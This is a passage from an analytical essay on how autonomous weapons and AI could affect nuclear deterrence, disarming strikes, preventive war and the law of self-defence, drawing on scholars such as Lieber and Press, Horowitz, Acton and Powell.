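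An attacker might also hope to avoid nuclear retaliation by using only conventional weapons. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable in the Texas National Security Review describes the worry that an attacker might expect its victim to hesitate before answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, even if the attack had badly damaged the victim's nuclear force.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

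Suppose a country keeps its nuclear missiles on 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. On average, 2.5 launchers would survive, each able to destroy a city.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 50 | Chance of destroying all 50 | Chance of destroying all 10 in a smaller force |
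|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 35% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 60% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | 99% |

Even a 95% chance of destroying each launcher is hard to reach, because the attacker has to find the launcher, follow it until a weapon arrives, and hit it. If those steps succeed 99%, 98% and 98% of the time, the chance of destroying it is 95%. If the attacker loses track of one launcher in five, that chance falls to 78%, and about 11 launchers survive.

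The 8% figure assumes that failures are independent. Drones that share the same software and communications may all work or all fail together. At the extreme, an attack could have a 95% chance of destroying every launcher and a 5% chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors would still be 2.5, but the chance of complete success would be 95% instead of 8%. An attacker confident in its system might find those odds tempting, despite the 5% risk of facing an intact nuclear arsenal.

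### The case that arsenals are becoming easier to destroy

In 2017 the political scientists Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. States have relied on hardened silos, concealment and large arsenals. More accurate weapons make silos easier to destroy, better sensors make hidden weapons easier to find, and cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons for an attacker to target. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today.

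Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, adds that planners used to aim no more than two missile warheads at a silo, because the first explosions could destroy later ones. Greater accuracy has eased that limit. By his figures, two American land-based warheads had a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96% chance now. If a third warhead is as effective as the other two, the chance rises to 99.2%, and the chance of destroying all of 50 silos rises from 13% to 67%.

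Halving a missile's typical miss distance also lets an attacker use a warhead with one-eighth of the explosive power, and Press expects conventional weapons to take on more of the task of destroying silos. This would upset a basic assumption of arms control. When only nuclear weapons could destroy silos, equal nuclear cuts removed some of the attacker's weapons along with some of its targets. The same cuts would leave many of those weapons in place if conventional ones can destroy silos too, while still reducing the number of targets.

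All this is the best-documented part of the case, but it concerns fixed silos and mostly nuclear warheads, and autonomy adds little to either. Autonomous systems would matter most for finding mobile targets. Press thinks this is also getting easier, because long-endurance drones can watch a site continuously and AI can pick out launchers and submarines from background noise.

He also expects missile defences to "mop up" some of the surviving weapons. If each of the 50 launchers has a 5% chance of surviving and its one missile has a 20% chance of getting through, the chance that no missile lands is about 60%. Defences that stop four missiles in five thus help the attacker as much as raising its success rate from 95% to 99%.

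### Following a launcher

Horowitz accepts that drones and AI could help track launchers but doubts that this makes a disarming strike practical. It takes time to send a launcher's position to a weapon and for the weapon to get there, and a launcher driving at 50 km/h can be 12 km away after 15 minutes. Unlike a conventional bomb, a nuclear explosion can make up for some of that error. An armed drone already overhead could strike almost at once, but the attacker would need one above every launcher at the same moment, all of them flying undetected over defended territory.

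The months-long fight between American drones and Iranian launchers in 2026 is evidence that drones can destroy many launchers one at a time. But an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation has to destroy all of its enemy's launchers almost at once.

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) object to two of Lieber and Press's assumptions. The first is that satellites passing every 24 minutes, helped by drones and other aircraft, could keep track of launchers whose crews use decoys and camouflage. In 24 minutes, the launcher in the example above could drive 20 km. The second is that all the attacker's sensors would be working. That is plausible in a surprise attack in peacetime, but much less so after weeks of conventional war, when the other side would have been shooting at them.

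In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated radar satellites trying to track mobile launchers. He found that tracking them would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that the defender could defeat the system with cheap countermeasures, some of which it already has. Cheaper satellites would reduce the cost but would not overcome the countermeasures.

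Armed forces still take the threat to mobile launchers seriously. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) considers whether new American mobile missile units could survive against China and suggests that disrupting Chinese surveillance may be crucial. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warns against assuming that progress will be slow. North Korea, for instance, developed its missiles and hydrogen bomb faster than most American analysts expected.

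### Finding a submarine

To destroy a missile submarine, a navy has to detect it, identify it, locate it precisely and follow it until a weapon arrives. To disarm a country, it has to do this to every missile submarine at nearly the same time. Horowitz and colleagues think cheap undersea drones would struggle at each step. Small vehicles carry sensors with short ranges. If each could search a circle with a 10 km radius, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 32,000 of them, plus replacements for those recharging. Gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature last much longer but are too slow to follow a submarine.

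The drones would also have trouble transmitting their findings. Underwater signals travel only short distances and carry little data, so the drones would need relays at the surface or in the air, which the defender could jam.

Detecting submarines takes fewer sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But according to Horowitz and colleagues, in 2019 only Chinese and British submarines had to pass through such waters to reach their main targets. China also had land-based missiles that could reach the same targets.

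Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why searching for a moving submarine takes so long. A methodical sweep of an area with a perfect sensor is certain to find a stationary object, but a moving submarine may slip into water that the searcher has already covered. Under the standard formula for a random search, the searcher has a 63% chance of finding the submarine in the time one full sweep would take and a 95% chance in three times as long, but the chance never reaches 100%. Real sensors also give false alarms. If a sensor's software makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in a million, it sends the searchers after 24 false contacts a day.

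Sanchez (2026) is also sceptical in the most recent technical study, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, which examines AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics for detecting submarines. He found that the only proposed method that improves detection is using AI to process passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise. He expects the gains to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

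The South China Morning Post describes a 2025 Chinese study, led by an engineer at a helicopter research institute, which found that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggests that the announcement may be psychological warfare. Even if the figure is right, a navy with a 95% chance of sinking each of ten submarines would have only a 60% chance of sinking all ten, and one survivor could carry enough warheads to devastate a country. The navy would also need to know roughly where to start looking.

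The risk is greater for submarines that stay close to home. Stefanick says Russia and China keep theirs in defended coastal waters, where very quiet attack submarines or undersea drones listening with passive sonar may be the most important threat in the near term. However, he expects new technology to help the defender more, because sensors, mines and drones are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than near someone else's.

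Press's best reply is that, for parts of the Cold War, the United States was trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often did not know how vulnerable its submarines were. A country's safest weapons could therefore become its most vulnerable without any visible sign. He also objects to testing each new sensor by itself, because the Americans combined many kinds of sensor with years of practice at following Soviet submarines.

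This shows that secret breakthroughs can happen, but it is weak evidence that another has happened. Submarines have become so quiet that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009. The United States also has about half as many attack submarines as in 1985. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *Correspondence*, argue that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical grounds for thinking that American missile submarines are vulnerable.

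The best evidence of whether missile submarines can stay hidden would be records of how often navies find each other's submarines and how long they manage to follow them, but navies keep those records secret. Government spending gives a hint. The US Navy has put its new class of missile submarine ahead of every other programme since 2013, which suggests that it expects submarines to stay hidden. If the United States suddenly began moving warheads onto trucks or keeping bombers in the air, that would suggest that it expected its submarines to be found.

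Horowitz concedes that his doubts depend on how fast AI, batteries and communications improve. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher thought it would take about 45 years for an algorithm to do mathematical research, but progress has already been far faster than that. Better software does not increase a small undersea drone's battery capacity or the range of its signals through water, though, so faster progress in AI undermines only part of his argument.

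### Why a defender may fear a strike that no one would risk

An attacker with an 8% chance of destroying all 50 launchers would have to be desperate to try. The defender may still worry, because it doesn't know the attacker's real success rate against each launcher. Suppose it thinks the rate is probably 95% but sees a 10% chance that a secret breakthrough has raised it to 99.9%. That unlikely breakthrough roughly doubles the defender's estimate of the chance of losing every launcher, to 16%.

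Governments also judge their own arsenals more strictly than scholars do. Press describes optimists who think even a small chance of nuclear retaliation will deter almost anyone. Nearly every nuclear-armed state has rejected that view when planning its own forces and has tried to make retaliation certain. China was the exception for many years, but it too has begun building a force that could survive an attack. So a government with 50 launchers may worry that its force might fail, even if its rival considers that force a strong deterrent.

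Horowitz and colleagues warn that a state that believes it is losing its deterrent may put its forces on higher alert or give commanders authority to launch, even if it is wrong. Sanchez's findings can therefore reduce the danger only if governments believe them. Press thinks a mixture of silos, mobile missiles, aircraft and submarines would help, because a government with several kinds of weapon has less reason to assume the worst when a warning is ambiguous.

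### Radars and command posts with two jobs

Many systems that control nuclear weapons also serve conventional forces. In a study by Russian and Chinese teams, the Carnegie Endowment uses the term "entanglement" for several related problems: missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases and support, and conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces or their command systems.

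Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, focuses on command systems, including early-warning radars and communications satellites. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, warns of "incidental attacks", in which a country strikes such a system to win a conventional war and damages its enemy's nuclear command system as a side effect. He thinks these attacks are becoming more likely, because conventional weapons are improving and the American, Russian and Chinese militaries all plan to attack command systems. They would also do more damage to the American nuclear command system than in the Cold War, because it now has fewer backups.

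New weapons can create more reasons for these attacks. If the United States deployed long-range conventional gliders, Russia's best means of detecting their launch would probably be its early-warning satellites. American commanders fighting a conventional war would then have a reason to attack satellites that also warn Russia of nuclear missiles. Autonomous weapons could add to the problem, because a swarm programmed to attack every radar of a certain type probably couldn't identify the ones that also detect nuclear missiles, and its commanders might be unable to call it off.

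Acton describes several ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war. A country that relied on launch on warning would face pressure to use its nuclear weapons before losing them once its radars were gone, and Acton thinks China may be moving towards that policy. The victim could also mistake a conventional attack on its command system for preparation for a nuclear strike, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Or its government could feel it must act while it still has the systems it would need to reduce the harm from a nuclear war, which he calls a "damage-limitation window".

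Suppose that, during a conventional war, officers see a 2% chance that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, and the enemy then destroys an early-warning radar. Assume that an enemy preparing a nuclear strike would attack the radar 90% of the time. If the radar serves only nuclear forces, an enemy without nuclear plans might attack it 1% of the time, so the chance that a nuclear strike is coming rises to about 65%. If the radar also guides conventional air defences, an enemy without nuclear plans might attack it 60% of the time, and the chance rises only to about 3%.

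Using a radar for both nuclear and conventional missions therefore makes an attack on it much more likely but much less alarming, if the victim remembers the radar's conventional role. But officers trained to watch for nuclear attack may react as though the chance were 65%. Acton's simplest proposal is to make both militaries more aware of this mistake.

A government that is aware of this still lacks the radar, though. In the earlier example of an alarm during a crisis, a second sensor that detected nothing lowered the estimated probability of a real attack from 98% to 34%. Without a second sensor, the government can't make that check.

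Avoiding these attacks can have serious drawbacks. NATO has few troops in the Baltic states and plans to reinforce them quickly if Russia invades. Acton expects that the United States would strike command systems deep inside Russia to gain time. Stationing more troops in the Baltic states in peacetime would reduce the need for such strikes, but Russia would see it as a provocation. There is a similar problem at sea, where the US Navy could threaten China's missile submarines while hunting its attack submarines.

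Russia's restraint after Operation Spiderweb is only modestly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to mistake the raid for the start of a nuclear strike. Russia would find it much harder to tell whether a similar raid by the United States was the start of one.

### Rapid defeat and risky automation

Autonomous weapons could frighten a nuclear state even without attacking its nuclear forces. A government losing a conventional war at machine speed may fear that it will be overrun, or its leaders killed, before it can decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It might plan to launch on warning, delegate launch authority in advance or, as Horowitz and colleagues note, adopt a policy of pre-emption. Horowitz added in 2026 that nuclear war plans already assume a conventional war is going badly, so a fast defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He sees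 a complication if conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, since a conventional campaign could then disable nuclear command as well.

Horowitz thinks a government's response to these threats depends on how confident it is that its nuclear forces would survive. A confident government has little to gain from an unreliable algorithm. One that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in a first strike may accept a higher risk of accidents in return for a better chance of retaliating. Like Johnson, he therefore expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted by automation than the United States. If he is right, better American drones for hunting launchers could lead a weaker rival to automate its nuclear forces.

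Russia's behaviour fits this prediction fairly well. In 2018 President Putin announced an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, now called Poseidon, as an answer to American missile defences, and Russian officers have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. By contrast, the American general in charge of nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop". But Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon can choose its own target. They calculated that the torpedo would take more than a day and a half to reach New York from the strait between Greenland and Iceland, so it might arrive after the two governments had agreed to stop fighting.

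Some Americans have also called for automation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a 2019 article by Lowther and McGiffin, who argued that the United States might need an AI-based system for ordering nuclear retaliation. If they feared that American leaders could no longer respond in time, their proposal supports Horowitz's reasoning. However, it comes from only two analysts and has not become policy.

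Autocracy could also explain the pattern. Horowitz points out that autocrats may prefer machines because they distrust their soldiers, and both Russia and North Korea are autocracies. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to observe a democracy that loses confidence in its nuclear forces, or an autocracy that gains it. China could provide the second case. If Horowitz is right and a larger arsenal makes China feel safer, it should become less interested in risky automation.

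Uncrewed nuclear forces might also make a nervous government feel safer. Horowitz and colleagues write that crews have flown B-2 bombers for about 40 hours at most, while an uncrewed aircraft that can refuel could stay up for several days, out of reach of an attack on its base. But nobody would be aboard to keep control of its nuclear weapons if its software or communications failed.

### Three stages of trust

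Horowitz predicts, from a model with three stages of trust, that people will overrate military AI at first and often underrate it later. He thinks the danger to stability is greatest in the first stage, the automation bias period. An attacker at this stage might believe that it has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher when the true figure is 95%. It would then put its chance of destroying all 50 launchers at 60% when it is really 8%.

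Accidents and disappointment then lead to a trust gap, in which people underestimate a system that has improved. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available. In a nuclear crisis, a trust gap could lead officers to ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. In the last stage, the calibrated period, experience brings people's trust into line with how well the system works.

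Horowitz presents this as a rough model and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype. He and Lauren Kahn also found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it. He adds that a small trust gap can be useful when officers are watching for nuclear missiles, because it makes them check the machine's output.

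Testing the model would require measuring repeatedly, over several years, both how well a system works and how much its users trust it. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 look like the first stage, and the US Air Force's decision to take away the batteries' authority to fire looks like the start of the second. But that decision reflected a trust gap only if the system had become safer than the Air Force believed; otherwise the Air Force was right to be cautious. Patriot crews had real missiles and aircraft to learn from, but nobody has tested a nuclear warning system against a real nuclear attack, or a plan for a disarming strike against a real arsenal. A government could therefore remain overconfident in either for years without finding out.

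## Attacking before a rival can deploy autonomous weapons

A government may also decide to attack years before any crisis, because it expects a rival to gain a weapon that will give the rival an advantage in future wars. This motive doesn't depend on false alarms or fear of a surprise attack. Each side may know exactly how strong the other is and still fail to reach a deal, because a rising state cannot commit to being generous once it is strong.

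### Why promises fail when power shifts

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, models two states that divide a benefit, such as the income from a territory, in each period. Either can instead go to war, which settles the division permanently but destroys part of the benefit. To avoid war, a state that is about to grow stronger has to make peace worth more to its rival than fighting now. It can give up the whole benefit in the current period, but any further concessions have to come later, when it will be strong enough to refuse them. If the shift in power is large and quick enough, the concessions that the rival can count on are worth less to it than fighting now, and no agreement can prevent war.

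In a simplified version, the benefit is worth 1 in each period. The declining state wins a war with probability p if it fights now and p − Δ if it fights in the next period, so Δ is the size of the shift. War lowers each side's payoff by c in every period from then on. The declining state values a benefit one period away at δ times the same benefit today, where δ is less than 1.

Suppose there are only two periods. A war now gives the declining state p − c in each, or (1 + δ)(p − c) in total. If it waits, it can get at most 1 today. Suppose that the rising state will then offer only what the declining state could get by fighting at the new odds, which is p − Δ − c. Waiting is worth at most 1 + δ(p − Δ − c), so the declining state fights now if

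δΔ > 1 − p + c

With p = 0.7, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.4, so Δ must exceed 0.44. The declining state would fight only if it expected its chance of winning to fall from 70% to about 25% or lower.

If the periods go on without end, the condition becomes

δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c)

and Δ need only exceed about 0.044. A fall from 70% to 65% is now enough. By waiting, the declining state gets 1 today instead of the 0.6 it expects from war, a gain of 0.4 that it receives once. In return it loses Δ in every later period. One later period makes that loss worth 0.9Δ today, but an endless series makes it worth 9Δ (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on).

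Both results assume the worst case for the declining state, in which the rising state later takes everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell assumes the declining state keeps those savings, so it gets p − Δ + c in later periods instead of p − Δ − c.

| Who later keeps the savings from peace | Δ needed for war, two periods | Δ needed for war, unlimited periods |
|---|---|---|
| The rising state | 0.44 | 0.044 |
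| The declining state | 0.64 | 0.24 |

On Powell's assumption, the savings recur in every period, just as the losses do, so a longer future lowers the threshold much less. Δ must exceed 2c, the two sides' combined cost of war, however patient the declining state is. Real bargaining probably falls between the two rows, and a government that expects its rival to behave as in the first row has far more reason to attack.

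The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose a rival's new weapons will eventually cut the declining state's chance of winning from 70% to 40%. If this happens in one period, the shift of 0.3 exceeds the threshold of 0.24, and war follows even under Powell's assumption. If it takes three periods, each shift is 0.1, and the two sides can adjust the division each period.

The threshold also depends on how long the damage from war lasts. If each side lost 0.1 only once, instead of in every period, the threshold in the bottom right of the table would fall from 0.24 to about 0.05. A government that expects a short war and a quick recovery is therefore much more willing to attack first than one that expects lasting damage.

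Powell shows that pre-emption works in the same way. A state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts the odds in the rival's favor. In the earlier example of a large first-strike advantage, striking second instead of first cut a state's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.3. That drop of 0.4 is twice the combined cost of the war.

Better information may not prevent a war of this kind. Powell points to the 1930s, when Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If inspectors confirmed that a rival was about to field a powerful autonomous force, the declining state would learn that it had little time left to attack before the balance of power shifted.

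Powell describes a second route to preventive war, in which a state is confident it can deter its rival but cannot afford to do so indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. Suppose two equal states each hold half of a benefit worth 1 per period, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of it. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 0.8, so war is worth 0.4 per period to each, and the winner no longer needs to arm against the loser. If deterrence costs each state more than 0.1 per period, peace is worth less than war. A long race in autonomous weapons could have this effect, though Eisenhower did not attack the Soviet Union.

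### Whether autonomous weapons shift power fast enough

A preventive attack makes sense only if a rival would otherwise gain a large advantage quickly and the attacker can stop it. Autonomous weapons usually meet neither condition.

Autonomous weapons are spreading to many states at once. By 2024, 16 countries had at least 24 models of loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, according to figures that Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite. These researchers expect autonomous weapons to become available worldwide whatever governments do, and they call restrictions on AI hardware and software futile. If two rivals acquire similar weapons a year apart, the later one is behind only for that year. The weapons also tend to improve in steps, with better navigation one year and better target recognition the next, which gives both sides time to adjust.

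An autonomous weapons program also has no single site, like a reactor, that an attacker could bomb. An engineer can copy targeting software to another building in minutes, and the computers that run it are on general sale. To stop a rival from deploying autonomous weapons, an attacker would have to destroy factories, stocks of drones and perhaps the companies that write the code, which would mean a wide war instead of one raid. A wide war costs more, and if the cost c rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the threshold for an unlimited future rises from 0.24 to 0.46.

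Some autonomous weapons are more like the reactor as targets for attack. Kratos, an American manufacturer, has said it can build several hundred of its Valkyrie uncrewed aircraft a year, at $2 million to $5 million each. Production on that scale needs large plants, which satellites can photograph and missiles can hit. Advanced chips also come from only a handful of countries. Governments announce target dates, too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give 2028 to 2030 as the dates by which China and Russia want large-scale automation of their armed forces to begin, and the Pentagon's new command has a target of October 2027. A nervous rival could see such dates as its last chance to attack.

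The fastest shift in power could come from software. A state with thousands of remotely piloted drones might make them autonomous with one update and become much stronger within a week. But outsiders cannot see whether a drone is autonomous, so a rival would struggle to know that the update was coming, and its only targets would be the drones themselves.

Autonomous weapons could also strengthen the motive for preventive attack by sparing the rival's soldiers. In Powell's model, the rising state later makes concessions to avoid the costs of war. If its machines will let it fight at no cost to itself, it has no reason to concede anything, and the threshold falls from 0.24 to 0.14. A government might therefore fear a rival's robot army partly because the rival would no longer be reluctant to use it.

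### What preventive attacks have achieved

Conditions were close to ideal for Israel's preventive raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. The target was a single above-ground reactor that was not yet running, and eight aircraft destroyed it in minutes. Iraq was already at war with Iran and in no position to retaliate. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, but Israel faced few other consequences. Iraq still went on to build a large secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein try harder to get one.

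In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, arguing mainly that they could not wait while it further developed its suspected weapons of mass destruction. The Bush administration called this policy "pre-emption", although no Iraqi attack was imminent. American-led inspectors later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The war, fought to prevent a shift in power that was not happening, lasted for years. It would be easier to wrongly suspect a rival of developing autonomous weapons than nuclear ones, because an autonomous weapons programme needs fewer distinctive materials and buildings.

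Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. *Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal?* reports that Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, Danny Danon, called the operation a "preventative strike" to dismantle Iran's nuclear programme. He said Israel also meant to kill those behind Iranian aggression and to stop Iran from carrying out its threats to destroy Israel. According to the Jerusalem Post, Israel was alarmed by Iran's growing missile force and by intelligence that Iran had renewed work on turning enriched uranium into weapons, and it saw an opportunity because Iran's allies around Israel had collapsed. CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* adds that months of Israeli air strikes had badly weakened Iran's air defences, which gave the United States a rare opportunity to bomb Iran later that month.

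That is close to Powell's logic, since Israel expected Iran to become stronger. The difference is that Israel also knew Iran was unusually weak at that moment and might soon recover. Recovery from a temporary weakness shifts power even if the rival never builds anything new.

*America's Airstrikes on Iran*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that Mossad agents and Israeli commandos worked on the ground in Iran and that drones struck from both inside and outside the country. The combined operations hit air defences, missile launch sites, command centres, scientists and military leaders. The paper compares the operation with Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers two weeks earlier.

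Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

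President Trump said the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme, but by February 2026 he said Iran had restarted it. On 28 February, during negotiations over the programme, the United States and Israel attacked again and began a much larger war. According to *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026), Trump's aims ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missiles to making sure it could never have a nuclear weapon. About a month into the war, American sources said the strikes had destroyed a third of Iran's arsenal and had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third.

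Assessments of the damage the attacks did to Iran's nuclear programme are mixed. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, estimates that they delayed it by three to five years. But nobody has shown that they destroyed Iran's uranium stockpile, which International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts at 441 kg. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who think Iran may still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further enrichment.

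A delay is worth much less than the permanent victory in Powell's model. If a period is a year, stopping the shift for good saves the declining state 9Δ in today's terms. Stopping it for three years saves 2.4Δ, and for five years 3.7Δ, so the attacker gets about a quarter to two-fifths of the value of a permanent victory. It then has to decide whether to attack again, as Israel and the United States had to after only eight months.

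The attacks also made Iran's nuclear programme harder to monitor. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since June 2025. At an IAEA meeting in November 2026, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that the war may be strengthening Iran's case for building a bomb. An attacker that knows less about a programme and has more reason to think its owner wants a weapon will be more tempted to launch another preventive strike.

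An attacker would probably get even less from striking an autonomous weapons programme. Enriched uranium takes years to make and is hard to replace. If bombs destroyed a drone factory, the owner would still have the software and could buy new parts, so the delay might be months. The attack would also give the rival a good reason to deploy the weapons quickly and without safeguards.

### Striking at a rival's AI projects

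The strongest recent case for prevention concerns AI systems that might one day design and direct such weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no major power would let a rival build AI far more capable than people and dominate the world with it. They expect states to sabotage any attempt, first through covert action and cyberattacks, then by bombing data centres if those fail. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think the threat of sabotage could keep every side from racing ahead. Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubted that it would keep the peace as nuclear deterrence has.

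Such a breakthrough would fit Powell's model far better than a new drone. If it left the declining state with no chance of winning a later war, Δ would be 0.7, above every threshold in the table. Large data centres are also visible from space and, unlike drone software, take years to build.

But war between nuclear powers might cost each side far more than 0.1 a period. If it cost 0.35, Δ would have to exceed 0.77 to rule out a peaceful deal. The declining state has only 0.7 to lose, so a deal could survive even a total shift in power. This holds only if the winner of the AI race would still fear a war afterwards. If its AI let it disarm the loser at no cost to itself, the threshold would drop to 0.42, and the declining state could again gain by attacking first. The case for sabotage therefore depends mainly on whether advanced AI would defeat a nuclear deterrent, which nobody knows.

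There are also practical objections. A satellite can show how large a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs or how close the developer is to a breakthrough. A government would have to guess when to strike and might guess wrong, as the United States did about Iraq's weapons. If progress is gradual, no single month would obviously be the last chance to strike. The developer can keep copies of its models elsewhere, and the threat of sabotage gives it reason to hide its work, spread it out and hurry. Covert sabotage is more likely than bombing because it is cheaper and easier to deny, but a state that discovers the sabotage may expect bombing to follow.

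### What international law permits

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this requires the state to wait until it is attacked. Leys (2020) reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that most experts now allow a state to act slightly earlier. They usually apply a test from the dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

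Lawyers often call a strike that meets this test "anticipatory self-defence". Leys, following the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, calls a strike "pre-emptive" only if it targets a specific course of action that will soon become an attack, and "preventive" if it targets a serious threat with no clear time or place. The legal case weakens as the threat becomes more distant, so it is weak for attacking a rival because it will have autonomous weapons in two years.

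Most international lawyers regard preventive self-defence as "legally untenable", according to Marko Milanovic, a scholar quoted by Middle East Eye. He judged Israel's attack of June 2025 "almost certainly illegal". According to an article in Just Security, states have no right to preventive self-defence, but the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. A state with powerful friends may therefore face few consequences for breaking the rule.

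A looser reading lets a state strike first in its "last window of opportunity" to defend itself. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts accepted this reading, but only if the enemy is clearly committed to attacking and the state would otherwise lose its chance to defend itself effectively. Israel and the United States had a closing window in the military sense, because Iran's air defences were weak and its programme was advancing. That alone doesn't show that Iran had decided to attack, so it doesn't meet both conditions.

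Fast weapons make each of these rules harder to accept. A state can tolerate waiting to be attacked first under Article 51 if it would lose a few drones, but not if it would lose its whole force. Thomas Franck, another scholar Leys cites, thought it absurd to make a state wait for a first strike that might be decisive.

Autonomous weapons make the *Caroline* test easier to meet but harder to apply honestly, because when two swarms are seconds apart, a state has no time to deliberate or to find out whether an attack is coming. Leys defends using the test for autonomous weapons by comparing them with nuclear weapons, arguing that both are fast. In 1996 the International Court of Justice left open the possibility that a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence. The comparison is weak, because the court was concerned with a state's survival, which few drone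 attacks would threaten.

Under the "last window" reading, the speed of autonomous weapons moves the window earlier. If nobody can stop a swarm after it takes off, the last chance to stop it is while it is still on the ground, or perhaps still in the factory. A government could then describe almost any preventive attack as its last chance. Only the requirement that the rival has clearly decided to attack limits this reading, and that decision is the hardest fact for outsiders to establish.

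A state that claims self-defence also has to show that the threat was real, which can be difficult. Leys gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone, which dives at enemy radars and destroys itself. If the radar had locked on first and only the drone had recorded it, the attack would destroy the evidence that justified it. A court also cannot question a machine as it could question a soldier about what he believed. Leys therefore expects judges to ask only whether an attack was actually under way, which would leave a state responsible when its software mistakenly detected one. He thinks this would encourage armed forces to record everything their weapons detect.

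Governments have paid little attention to these questions. Leys examined the Pentagon's 2012 directive and papers from the United States, Russia and China for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and found that none of them considered when such a weapon could lawfully start a war.

Some lawyers avoid the question of imminence by arguing that the war had already begun. The Israel Democracy Institute noted that the Israeli army called the June 2025 attack pre-emptive without mentioning Article 51, and suggested that the attack could be seen as a new phase of an existing conflict. Orakhelashvili (2025), in *Legal debate on the conflict between Israel and Iran*, found that Israel's 17 June letter to the Security Council gave little legal detail. The Lieber Institute's *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy* discusses when one round of attacks ends and the next begins.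 The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell replies, in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, that armed conflict means an exchange of organised fighting, and that there was none when Israel attacked. The same dispute returned in 2026, when critics of the new strikes found no evidence of an imminent Iranian attack and *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defended the strikes.

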